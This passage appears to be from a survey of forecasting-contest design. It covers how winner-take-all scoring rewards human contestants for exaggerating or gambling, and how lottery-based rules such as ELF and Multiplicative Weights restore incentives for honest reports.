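In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) discuss a real case of this kind in connection with rankings of AI forecasters. A system that answered questions in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025 could have raised its chance of a top score by treating the result of the presidential election as certain. It might have done better to assume whichever result would make the remaining questions easier to predict, even if that result was less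 likely. They show that the gamble also works under the log score, using a coin of unknown bias in place of the election.

### How often the most accurate forecaster wins

A contest can pick the wrong winner even if nobody behaves strategically. Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The 300 contestants differed only in accuracy. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a typical amount σ, too high or too low at random, and σ ranged evenly from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst.

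Between two contestants, the more accurate one usually scored better. A contestant whose σ was smaller by 0.05 had about a 75% chance of the better score, and a difference of 0.10 raised that chance to about 90%. But the tournament winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300 contestants, and the most accurate contestants never won.

Aldous explains that the best few contestants make almost the same forecasts and so get almost the same score, as if they were one person. Those further down the ranking make forecasts that differ from one another, and some of these contestants, by luck, err mostly in the direction of what happened.

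The mean and spread of a contestant's lead over a perfect forecaster, who states the true probabilities, show why the winner tends to come from around 100th place. A contestant with a typical error of σ has an expected total Brier score 100σ² worse than the perfect forecaster's, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 8.2σ. To win by a full point, a contestant with σ = 0.1 has to be about 2.4 standard deviations luckier than average. A contestant with σ = 0.05 has too little spread and one with σ = 0.2 is too inaccurate, so each would have to be about 3 standard deviations luckier. The contestant ranked 100th in this simulation has σ = 0.1. She and those ranked near her each have less than a 1% chance of such a score, but there are enough of them that one will often get it.

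The result depends on some contestants being nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, for example by letting σ range from 0.15 to 0.45, the better contestants became more likely to win, although the best still won less often than one might expect. The better contestants' forecasts then also differ from one another, so they too can be lucky.

The least realistic assumption, as Aldous acknowledges, is that contestants' errors are independent. People who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a real field of 300 covers fewer combinations of forecasts than the simulated one, and luck affects the result less. Aldous also quotes evidence from a series of real tournaments whose organisers moved each year's top performers into elite teams. These "superforecasters" stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions. Their first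 results can't have been mostly luck, though this evidence is about a group of high scorers rather than a single winner.

Adding questions makes the best forecaster more likely to win, but the improvement is slow. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, cite a result that if all entrants are honest, the number of questions needed to identify the best one grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. That number also depends on how close the leading forecasters are in skill. In Aldous's first simulation, the arithmetic above suggests that using 400 questions instead of 100 would move the most likely winner only from around 100th in skill to around 50th. This may not matter much to the sponsor, because the contestant ranked 100th has an expected Brier score of about 0.178 per question, against 0.168 for someone who knows the true probabilities.

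## Strategic forecasts in human contests: the evidence

Most of the direct evidence that contestants misreport comes from their own accounts, and some of the most detailed accounts are about a basketball contest. Each March, Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science competitions, invites people to forecast the American college championship. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams, but only the 63 games played count toward the ranking. Until at least 2018, Kaggle ranked entries by log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

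### Betting on an upset

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. The top five entries earned prizes. In an interview with Kaggle, which Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he had searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. He did this in three steps:

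1. He modelled the probability of each team winning each game. An honest entrant would submit these figures.
2. He modelled what his competitors were likely to submit.
3. He used the two models together to choose the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Lopez adds in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament* that Landgraf simulated his rivals' entries. With simulated rivals and games, a computer can count how often an entry wins a prize, then change the entry slightly and count again. Ann reasoned in the same way when she chose 0.91 to beat Ben's 0.90, but Landgraf had to consider hundreds of rivals and 63 games.

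Even an entry built this way usually loses. Before the 2018 contest, which gave prizes only to the top three, Landgraf estimated his chance of winning a prize at about 4%. An average entrant in a field of 440 would have had a 0.7% chance.

A cruder strategy, which requires no model of the rivals, is to pick a weak team in the first round and say it is certain to win. Lopez, who won the first contest in 2014 with Greg Matthews, estimated that under a few assumptions one such pick would have raised their chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. If the upset had a 1 in 5 chance, the pick would have ruined their entry 4 times in 5. To reach 1 in 15 overall, the entry would have needed a 1 in 3 chance of winning the contest when the upset happened.

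One game can matter this much because good entries have such similar scores. Arfa (2015), whose team finished 79th of 341, reported a log loss of 0.439 per game for that year's winner and 0.489 for the median team, a gap of 3.15 over 63 games. If an entrant states 100% for a team that everyone else gives 5%, and that team wins, the entrant gains 3.0 on them, which would lift a median entry almost to the top. Arfa noted that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had adjusted their forecasts for a few games by hand.

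In 2014, one entrant submitted the same forecasts several times under different names, changing only which upset he picked. In one entry he correctly picked Mercer to beat Duke, and he placed ahead of Lopez and Matthews before Kaggle disqualified him. The rules allowed each entrant two entries. Lopez and Matthews used theirs to cover both results of the final. One entry gave teams from one half of the draw a 100% chance of winning that game, and the other entry did the same for teams from the other half, so one of the two was certain to get a perfect score on it. Lopez estimated that this roughly doubled their chance of winning the contest. They chose not to pick upsets, although they knew this made them less likely to win.

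Winners' accounts make gambling look more common than it is, because few people ask the losers what they did. Lopez mentions a team called BAYZ that picks upsets. It finished third in 2016 and in the bottom 15 in each of the next two years. If one entrant in ten picks an upset, and this improves their chance of winning by as much as Lopez estimated, about 23% of winners will have picked one. Still, the incentive to gamble may have grown with the number of entries, which LaRock (2026) puts at 3,485 in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*.

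### A contest on the events of 2022

Early in 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander asked 508 people for probabilities on 71 yes/no questions about the coming year. He described the outcome in *Who Predicted 2022* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten. The winner under the log score was Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, who said he had structured his answers to maximize his probability of winning. He modelled that probability as

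(probability that the forecasts are accurate) / (local density of competitors with similar forecasts).

Suppose an entrant thinks war has a 30% chance, and that 450 of 500 entries are suited to a peaceful year and 50 to a war. An entry suited to peace has about a 0.7/450, or 0.16%, chance of winning, while one suited to war has about a 0.3/50, or 0.6%, chance. To maximize her chance of winning, she should submit an entry suited to war, although she thinks peace is more than twice as likely.

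Kupyn thought others were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. He also expected an invasion to push inflation and asset prices far from the consensus, so he gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have given in isolation. This is the same strategy as the gamble on a single election in the previous section. Kupyn wrote that his forecasts would probably have been much worse than the average entrant's if Russia had not invaded, but he didn't mind that risk "since last place was no worse than second".

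Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, had announced his strategy when he entered. According to the entry form, contestants could gain no strategic advantage by giving anything but their honest predictions. He replied that this was false, that he cared only about his chance of doing very well, and that he was "just being overconfident", even though this slightly lowered his expected score. He added that he would have been honest if Alexander had simply asked for honesty.

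Another entrant saw the same incentive but did not act on it, writing in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that some overconfidence is optimal for anyone who wants to come first. Alexander also published advice from three other prize winners in the 2022 contest, and none of them mentioned adjusting forecasts to beat the other entrants.

Kupyn's and Stein-Perlman's accounts show that strong forecasters sometimes misreport on purpose. Neither man published the probabilities he believed beside the ones he stated, so we can't tell from their accounts how much they misreported. Kupyn's forecasts differed from the crowd's partly because he sincerely disagreed with it about the war.

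### What distortion earns in simulated contests

In a simulation, the programmer sets the forecasters' beliefs and so knows exactly how far each report departs from them. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated contests under the scoring rule of Metaculus, a forecasting site. For each question, forecasters predict a quantity by stating a bell-shaped distribution, and they score better the more probability they place near the true value.

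In the smallest contest, one forecaster faces 30 rivals on five questions, and the top three win. She knows the true distribution for each question, which has a standard deviation of about 20 units, while her rivals make errors. If everyone were equally skilled, she would have a 9.7% chance of winning.

| Her strategy | Chance of a top-three place |
|---|---|
| Honest on all five questions | 13.46% |
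| One question distorted: mean by 50 units, standard deviation by 12 | 16.2% |
| Two questions distorted: standard deviation by 10, mean unchanged | 17.3% |

Sempere and Lawsen ran 5,000 simulations of each strategy, so each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point. They reported the best of the many distortions they tried, which favours lucky results. The advantage over honesty is too large to be mostly luck, but the difference between the two distorted strategies could be mostly luck. They also found that the gain from distorting the forecast on a single question was much smaller once a contest had about ten questions.

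They tested yes/no questions in a contest with ten questions and 35 forecasters, run 10,000 times. The forecasters were of four types:

- Ten were skilled and honest, with small errors.
- Ten were equally skilled but moved every forecast slightly towards 0 or 1.
- Five were equally skilled but took the question closest to 50% and stated 0 or 100% for it at random.
- Ten were unskilled, with errors up to four times as large.

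The five forecasters who gambled on one question reached the top five most often, followed by the unskilled forecasters and then those who exaggerated every forecast a little. The skilled and honest forecasters reached the top five least often.

The gamble improves a forecaster's chance of winning because it makes her total score vary much more while making it only slightly worse on average. An honest forecaster who states 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome. A gambler who states 0% or 100% gets either 0 or 1, so half the time she scores 0.25 better than the honest forecasters, whose totals differ only slightly.

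A third simulation had 100 forecasters and 30 questions. A forecaster who knew the true distribution and reported it reached the top five about 10% of the time. Skilled forecasters who overstated their certainty on five questions reached the top five about 15% of the time. Some unskilled forecasters who put their estimates in the wrong place did about as well, because spread raised the chance of a high rank whether it came from strategy or error.

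These simulated rivals don't adapt when they are beaten, and the fact that a strategy works doesn't prove that anyone uses it. Sempere and Lawsen do give some evidence about real forecasters. One forecaster, in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, commented on a question about whether the American government would sue a large technology company. He wrote that a yes would earn him a lot of points, while the question probably couldn't resolve no for five years, by which time he wouldn't care about his score.

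Contestants can also compete by withholding information. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had commented less over time, especially in contests with cash prizes, after realizing that sharing wasn't advantageous. Half of the site's top ten had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that the incentives lowered these rates, but they have no comparison group without them.

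### Economists who publish their forecasts

Professional economists compete in less formal contests. *Business Week* used to profile the economist whose forecast for the past year had come closest, though reporters had little reason to name the worst forecaster. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner to honour its most accurate forecaster.

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) model forecasters who share the same information and agree on the probability of every possible growth rate. Employers reward them for accuracy and for publicity, which is split among those who predict the exact figure. A forecaster who wants only publicity therefore picks the growth rate x that maximizes f(x)/n(x), where f(x) is its probability and n(x) is the number of people forecasting it. Kupyn used the same ratio to choose his entry.

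When everyone does this, the ratio evens out. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. In equilibrium, 50 of them forecast 2%, 25 forecast 1% and 25 forecast 3%, so they appear to disagree although their beliefs are identical. Ottaviani and Sørensen's winner-take-all model, described earlier, also predicts too much spread.

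If employers value accuracy too, forecasts move closer to the mean. Laster and colleagues therefore predicted that forecasters would stray furthest from the consensus in industries where publicity is worth most. They tested this on 1,197 forecasts of the next year's growth, made by 129 firms in the *Blue Chip* survey from 1976 to 1995. Banks and industrial corporations, which they expected to care most about accuracy, tended to stay closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from publicity, tended to produce the outlying forecasts. The industries did not differ much in whether their forecasts leaned high or low.

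The consensus forecast's typical error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's, and only one of 38 long-standing participants beat the consensus over the whole period. Forecasters who wanted only accuracy could have stayed close to the previous month's consensus, which changed little between November and December. But the 22% gap does not measure exaggeration, because averaging also cancels honest errors.

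Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* examines whether forecasters change as their careers advance. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes his sample as 118 economists and 15 statistical models in *Business Week*'s year-end surveys from 1971 to 1992. Growth forecasts lay 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus for every ten more years of experience, a substantial difference when growth is often only 2% or 3%. The more experienced forecasters were also less accurate.

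A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), repeated the test on the bank's own survey and contradicted Lamont's result. It argues that a difference in method between the surveys can explain both findings. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey does not attach names to individual forecasts. If anonymity explains the conflicting results, they support Lamont's view, because an anonymous forecaster gets no publicity from a bold forecast.

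### Strategy or sincere error

Overconfidence could also produce scattered forecasts. Laster and colleagues cite Ehrbeck and Waldmann's suggestion that forecasters give the consensus too little weight because they sincerely overrate their own judgement. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) finds that individual forecasters typically overreact to information, and explains this by how people form beliefs. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that patterns found in professional forecasts extend to people who don't call themselves professional forecasters, and who presumably have less publicity to win.

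A forecaster may also have a reason to bias her forecasts that is unrelated to her rivals. For example, her employer may suffer more from an unexpected recession than from an unexpected boom. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that even a slight imbalance of this kind can make a rational forecaster fail the standard tests of rationality.

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why deviations vary with the employer, although overconfident people may be more likely to become independent consultants. Lamont's best evidence on this point follows economists over time. Those who stayed with one employer changed little, while the 11 who founded firms bearing their own names began to stray much further from the consensus. Their temperament presumably didn't change when they changed jobs, but growing confidence may have led them both to start a firm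 and to make bolder forecasts. The sample is also small. Researchers would need to know the economists' private beliefs to settle the question, but the surveys record only their published forecasts.

### When exaggeration improves the average

In the model of Lichtendahl and colleagues, competition improves a large crowd's average, and the benefit can be large. In the earlier example, competition raises the weight on each private clue from one fifth to three quarters. The errors below assume that one direct observation has a typical error of 1.

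| Reports | Typical error of one forecaster | Typical error of a very large crowd's average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Competitive | 1.08 | 0.18 |

When the forecasts of a very large crowd are averaged, the only remaining error comes from the shared information. The average of honest forecasts contains four fifths of the error in that information, while the average of competitive forecasts contains a quarter.

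The sponsor can get the same benefit from honest reports if she knows the shared estimate. She multiplies the honest average by five and subtracts four times the shared estimate. This leaves the average of the private clues, which is almost exactly right in a very large crowd. She could make a similar correction to competitive reports, but she would also need to know how much the forecasters cared about winning.

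For probabilities, Witkowski and colleagues point to methods such as the extremized mean, which averages the forecasts and then pushes the result towards 0 or 1. The sponsor makes this adjustment so that forecasters don't have to exaggerate their own forecasts, and she can use past questions to decide how large it should be.

The size of the improvement varies in practice. In Alexander's contest, a simple average of all 508 entries beat 84% of the entrants, and a more refined method beat 85%. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. The experimenters randomly assigned each person either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities and compete for rank on the Brier score. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. Neither comparison includes both competitive and honest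 forecasts from the same people, so neither tests whether competition improves the average.

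## Contest rules that keep honest reports optimal

A sponsor who wants honest forecasts can pay every entrant in proportion to her score, but most sponsors prefer to offer one large prize. Witkowski and colleagues give two reasons: paying one winner is simpler than paying hundreds of entrants, and a large prize attracts attention. They doubt that Netflix's competition to predict film ratings would have drawn as much interest without its $1,000,000 prize. Several researchers have therefore looked for rules that keep the single prize without rewarding misreports.

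### Subtracting rivals' scores, and dividing by them

In 2004, Kilgour and Gerchak proposed paying each forecaster her own score minus the average score of her rivals, which is the peer score described earlier. These payments always add up to zero, because whatever one forecaster gains from her score, her rivals lose in total.

Subtracting an amount that Ann's report can't affect leaves her best report unchanged, even if she thinks her rivals know more than she does.

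An example from Witkowski and colleagues shows how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting if the sponsor divides her score by everyone's total. Let a forecaster's points on a question be one minus her Brier score, so points run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. Ann believes an event has a 50% chance, and Ben reports 100%. The sponsor could set Ann's chance of the prize equal to her share of their combined points, or he could start her at 50% and add half the difference (her points minus Ben's).

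| Ann states | Dividing: chance if the event happens | Dividing: chance if it does not | Dividing: overall chance | Subtracting: overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 42.9% | 100% | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.80 | 49.0% | 100% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| 0.99 | 50.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 50.5% |

If the event doesn't happen, Ben gets no points, so under division Ann wins no matter how few points she has. She loses nothing by scoring badly then, so she can fit her report to the case in which the event happens. Under subtraction, a point is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens.

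Setting each contestant's odds of winning by dividing her score by the total doesn't distort her incentives if the total never changes. Witkowski and colleagues mention prediction markets that use play money. If no money leaves the market, the traders' balances always add up to the same amount, so a sponsor can draw the winner with odds proportional to the balances. A trader then has the best chance of winning if she maximizes her expected balance.

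Multiplying a forecaster's score by a weight based on rivals' reports can also reward misreporting. Witkowski and colleagues examine a rule for four forecasters that gives Ann's score more weight when two of her rivals state high probabilities. Ann would report honestly if those reports were fixed, but her rivals have some evidence of their own, so they tend to state high probabilities when the event is going to happen. In the example, Ann believes the event has an 80% chance of happening. She expects her score to have a weight of 0.60 if it happens and 0.45 if it doesn't, so her best report is about 84%.

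### A lottery with better odds for better forecasts

A contest with one prize can't make negative payments or split the money. Witkowski and colleagues solve this by turning the payments of Kilgour and Gerchak into odds. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, draws the winner at random. With n entrants, each entrant's chance of winning on a single question is

1/n + (1/n) × (her points − the average points of the others).

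The difference in brackets is never below −1, so no entrant's chance is negative. The differences add up to zero across entrants, so the chances add up to 1.

In the earlier contest, Ann believes 80% and Ben states 90%. An honest report earns Ann 0.96 points to Ben's 0.99 if the event happens, and 0.36 to his 0.19 if it doesn't. Her chance of winning is therefore 48.5% if it happens and 58.5% if it doesn't, or 50.5% overall.

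| Ann states | Chance under ELF | Chance if the best score wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (honest) | 50.5% | 20% |
| 0.91 | 49.9% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 49.4% | 80% |

Under ELF, a misreport of size d lowers a forecaster's chance of winning by d²/n. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she either wins the prize or doesn't, and a higher chance of winning is always better. But the prize must be worth the same to her however the event turns out.

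For a contest with many questions, ELF averages each entrant's chances over all of them, which is equivalent to picking one question at random and holding the lottery on that question alone. Honest reporting remains optimal even if the questions are closely related. ELF also works for estimates of a quantity. In the earlier example, one of three forecasters could gain by reporting 0.49 instead of 0.5, but under ELF doing so would slightly reduce her chance of winning.

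The drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. No entrant's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster facing 99 very poor ones wins at most 2% of the time. Real entrants differ much less in skill. In Aldous's simulated tournament of 300 contestants, described earlier, the most accurate would have a 0.343% chance of winning under ELF, the least accurate 0.313%, and someone who answered 50% to every question 0.316%.

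Witkowski and colleagues prove that with two forecasters and one event, no honest rule gives the more accurate forecaster a higher chance of winning than ELF does. The result covers only rules that treat entrants alike, respond smoothly to their reports and always give the more accurate forecaster the better chance.

### Why the log score does not fit

ELF requires points between 0 and 1. The log score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gave a very small probability to something that then happened would have a negative chance of winning, which is impossible.

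Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters, every smooth rule that treats them alike and keeps honest reports optimal is ELF with some bounded score. A bounded score can't rank forecasters as the log score does, so no such rule can either. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and Ann reports 0% while Ben reports 2%. Both are wrong by one percentage point, so they have the same expected Brier score, and ELF with that score gives each a 50% chance of winning. But Ann's expected log score is minus infinity, because the event might happen, while Ben's is finite.

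A sponsor can bound the log score by restricting what forecasters may state. If he accepts only probabilities from 1% to 99%, the score runs from about −4.6 to −0.01, and he can rescale it to fit ELF. A forecaster who believes 0.1% then has to state 1%. Forecasting sites already use such restrictions. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the log score for questions about a quantity has no maximum in theory, so the site limits how sharply peaked a forecast can be.

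### One lottery per question

Witkowski and colleagues also propose I-ELF (independent ELF), which holds a separate ELF lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A better forecaster has slightly better odds in each lottery, so her chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, with no 2/n limit.

Honest reporting is still optimal for Ann if she believes the questions are independent, meaning that neither the outcome of one question nor her rivals' reports on it would change her belief about another. An honest report then maximizes her chance of winning each lottery, and any increase in that chance lowers every rival's chance by the same amount. Since any one lottery may decide the contest, a better chance in it always improves her chance of winning overall.

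This argument fails if the questions are related. Suppose three questions always come out the same way. Ben states 100% on each, and Ann believes 50%. If she reports honestly, her chance in each lottery is 37.5% if the events happen and 87.5% if they don't. If they don't happen, she will probably win at least two lotteries anyway, so a slightly better chance in one of them adds less to her chance of the prize. She should therefore raise her reports, because her errors matter more if the events happen. Stating about 61% on all three questions gives her a 64.8% chance of the prize, against 63.7% for honesty.

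I-ELF also needs many questions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, which calls this rule ELF, shows that the number grows in proportion to n log n. Suppose a contest has 100 questions, one perfect forecaster and 99 hopeless ones. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, so she expects to win two. Each of the others expects to win about one, but the luckiest of the 99 will probably win four or more.

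### Nearly honest reports from fewer questions

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* gets round this by accepting small misreports. It borrows a method called Multiplicative Weights from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which of several experts to follow. The sponsor adds up each entrant's points over all the questions and draws the winner with odds proportional to

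exp(η × total points),

where η is a small positive number that he chooses. If η is 0.01, one extra point improves an entrant's odds against each rival by about 1%, whether she is far ahead or far behind. If η is very large, the highest total almost always wins, as in an ordinary contest.

When η is small, Ann's chance of winning is nearly proportional to her score. The paper proves that she should never misreport by more than 4η, provided that η is below 0.25 and she believes the questions are independent. For any report further from her belief than that, some other report gives her a better chance of winning whatever her rivals report. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on how much she can gain by lying. A sponsor could limit her gain by drawing most winners at random, but he would then learn little about how far her reports were from her beliefs.

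Drawing the winner this way is mathematically the same as adding a suitable random amount to each total and giving the prize to the highest result. If η is 0.01, the random amounts have a standard deviation of about 128 points. No single question can then have much effect on who wins, so Ann has little to gain from gambling on it. This is similar to the earlier result about two well-matched rivals, except that here the sponsor creates the uncertainty. As the sponsor adds questions, a more accurate forecaster's lead keeps growing while the noise stays the same size, so her lead eventually outweighs it.

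The paper concludes that the number of questions needed grows only with log(n)/ε², where ε is the largest allowed gap between the winner's expected Brier score and the best forecaster's. No rule can improve on this rate even if everyone is honest, so strategic behaviour does not increase the number of questions the sponsor needs, "up to constant factors". The table shows how many questions are enough, by the paper's formulas, to guarantee a 90% chance of a winner within 0.1 of the best.

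| Rule | 100 entrants | 10,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Best score wins, if everyone were honest | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| I-ELF | 410,000 | 64 million |
| Multiplicative Weights | 152,000 | 244,000 |

The constant factor is about 110 for both sizes of contest. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer questions may be enough, but the tolerance of 0.1 is very loose. In Aldous's first simulation, the worst of the 300 contestants was 0.09 worse than the best, so a winner picked at random would have met that tolerance. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 multiplies every figure in the table by 100.

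In a contest of ordinary size, Multiplicative Weights does little better than plain ELF. With 100 questions and η at 0.01, the noise is larger than the highest possible total, and the best contestant in Aldous's field would have odds of winning only about 9% better than the worst contestant's. A larger η would favour skill more but weaken the guarantee of honesty. The paper acknowledges that entrants may still spend time modelling their rivals rather than studying the questions.

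### Questions that move together

The guarantee for Multiplicative Weights also assumed that the questions are independent. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Each question can depend arbitrarily strongly on the other questions in its block, which has at most b questions, but everything outside the block, taken together, must change its probability by less than a small amount c. The paper's example is local elections across the United States, where races in the same state form a block because they share local issues, and national trends have a small effect on all of them.

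Under these conditions, entrants should misreport by no more than 4bη + c, and the number of questions needed grows with b² log(n)/ε². With 100 entrants, a tolerance of 0.1 and blocks of ten, the formula requires about 36 million questions. It also requires c to be below 0.005, so the outcomes of all races in other states could change the forecast for a given race by at most half a percentage point, though a national swing would often change it by more.

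The extension doesn't help with the earlier example of 40 questions that depend on one election. The outcomes of a few reveal who won, which moves the probability for every other question from 50% to about 90% or 10%. Each block would have to include all 40 questions, and the formula always requires more questions than a block contains.

Under some kinds of correlation between events, no contest rule can reliably identify the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues consider a set of events that either all happen or all fail to happen. Ann states 40% for each and Ben states 60%. However many events there are, the sponsor learns only as much as he would from one of them, so he can't reliably tell which forecaster is right.

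Frongillo and colleagues also note that every entrant must believe the correlations are as weak as the theorem assumes. An entrant who wrongly thinks that all the events move together may still misreport. The sponsor could keep entrants honest by asking for the probability of every combination of outcomes and holding one ELF lottery on the answers. But 20 yes/no questions have more than a million combinations, and the 2/n limit would apply again. It is more practical to ask the questions one at a time and reveal each answer before asking the next. Entrants can then take earlier outcomes into account, which removes some of the difficulty.

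### Sharing the prize by score

A sponsor can avoid lotteries by dividing the prize money among many entrants, as Metaculus does. Metaculus' *New Tournament Scoring* explains that the site ranks entrants by the sum of their scores. The site considered sharing the money in proportion to these totals, but found that everyone would receive a very small part of the pool, and it wanted to give top forecasters more.

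Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with five forecasters, 30 questions and a $1,000 pool, listing each forecaster's total score, "take" and percentage of the prize. A simple way to favour the top forecasters is to square each total to get the take, counting negative totals as zero. The table applies this formula to the example's peer scores and compares it with dividing the pool in proportion to positive totals.

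| Forecaster | Total peer score | Share if proportional | Share if squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, +40 on every question | 1,200 | 57% | 76% |
| Equally good, but joined halfway | 600 | 29% | 19% |
| Good, +10 on every question | 300 | 14% | 5% |
| Bad, −20 on every question | −600 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor, −50 on every question | −1,500 | 0 | 0 |

Both steps can reward gambling. When negative totals count as zero, an entrant who is likely to finish near or below zero gains from a lucky result but loses nothing from an unlucky one. Squaring rewards variance even for an entrant safely above zero, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its mean plus its variance.

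Suppose a large contest has 50 independent questions. Ann believes each event has a 70% chance, while her rivals' reports cluster around 50%. Her peer score on each question is their average Brier score minus hers. The table assumes each unit of take is worth a fixed amount, which is roughly true in a large contest, and sets her expected prize from honest reports to 100.

| Ann states | Expected total | Standard deviation | Expected prize if proportional | Expected prize if squared |
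|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 2.00 | 1.30 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.62 | 97 | 106 |
| 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 86 | 99 |

If the sponsor shares the money in proportion to positive totals, Ann's best report is about 71%. If he squares those totals first, it is about 75%. With 200 questions, her best report under squaring falls to 71%, because her expected total grows faster than its spread. Metaculus (2024) describes a tournament for AI forecasters with more than 300 questions. The exaggeration there would be below one percentage point if the questions were independent.

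An entrant who knows no more than her rivals and believes 50% on every question earns almost nothing by reporting honestly, because her total stays near zero. Under proportional sharing, she does best by stating about 59% or 41% at random, which gives her a 27% chance of a positive total and an expected prize of about 5% of Ann's honest one. Under squaring, her best gamble earns about 1.3% of Ann's. Squaring makes skilled forecasters exaggerate a little more, but leaves less prize money for unskilled gamblers.

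Related questions make gambling far more profitable. In the contest with 40 questions about one election, an entrant who states 90% on every question gains 6.4 points relative to honest entrants if party A wins and loses 19.2 if party B wins. If losses counted, she would expect to lose 6.4 points on average. If negative totals count as zero, she instead expects to receive 3.2 under proportional sharing, while an honest entrant gets about zero.

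The sponsor can give every entrant an equal share of the pool at the start and then adjust the shares by score, so that a bad score loses money. If the sponsor sets the shares with the ELF formula, honesty is exactly optimal for anyone who is risk neutral and has no other reason to misreport. But in Aldous's field of 300, with a pool of $30,000, the best contestant would expect about $103 and the worst about $94. Metaculus wanted to avoid payouts this flat. ELF's lottery version awards one large prize instead, while giving each entrant the same expected payout as the shares would.

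### Attention, fairness and the purpose of the contest

A lottery keeps the large prize that attracts publicity, but the sponsor may find the result hard to defend. Metaculus describes its competitions as "skills-based" and says an algorithm or a panel of judges applies objective criteria to the entries. Under ELF, someone who answers 50% to everything will often beat the best forecaster. In some countries, the sponsor may also have to comply with lottery laws.

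Under ELF, people also gain by entering more than once. Every entry starts with a 1/n chance of winning, so someone who submits ten copies under different names is almost ten times as likely to win. The sponsor therefore needs to verify entrants' identities. Contests that pay by score often have a similar rule already. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, for example, allows each user only one bot that can win prizes.

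Whether these drawbacks matter depends on what the sponsor wants. If he mainly wants accurate probabilities for his own decisions, ELF's honest reports, which he can combine however he likes, matter more to him than a deserving winner. If he wants to find the best forecaster, perhaps to hire her, he learns almost nothing from who wins a lottery over 100 questions. He could draw the winner by lottery and then hire whoever scored best, but if entrants expect this, the job becomes a prize for the best score, which again gives them a reason to misreport.

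Public rankings cause the same problem. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site awards medals by rank, with gold for the top 1%, so an entrant may gain from exaggerating even if the prize money rewards honesty. ELF's incentive for honesty is also weak in a large contest. With 300 entrants and a prize of $30,000, someone who exaggerates every forecast by ten percentage points reduces her expected winnings by $1.

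## Stakes the forecaster cannot influence

A forecaster who is paid in proportion to her score may also gain or lose money from the event itself. For example, someone who forecasts her company's sales may own its shares. A stake in the outcome doesn't by itself give her a reason to misreport.

Suppose Ann owns a vineyard. She will have $200,000 at the end of the season if there is no frost and $100,000 if there is. A sponsor asks her for the probability of frost and pays her $100 times one minus her Brier score. If she believes p and states r, she expects to end up with

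200,000 − 100,000p + 100 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²).

Ann's report appears only in the last term, which is largest when r = p. If she values money linearly, she should therefore report honestly, even though the frost would cost her a thousand times more than she could earn from the forecast. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, treat such a stake as an outcome-dependent addition, which, as noted earlier, leaves a proper rule proper. This reasoning applies when Ann can't affect the frost and her report can't affect what she loses from it, unlike in the cases in the next section.

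### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

Most people don't value money linearly. An extra dollar probably matters more to Ann after a frost, when she has less. She can therefore hedge, using the forecast payment as insurance, by overstating the chance of frost. This raises her payment if the frost comes and lowers it if it doesn't.

Let u(W) be the satisfaction, or utility, that Ann gets from wealth W, and let u′(W) be the value to her of one more dollar. Her wealth, including the forecast payment, is W₁ if the event happens and W₀ if it doesn't. If she raises her report slightly, her payment rises in proportion to 1 − r if the event happens and falls in proportion to r if it doesn't. At her best report, the expected gain and loss in utility balance:

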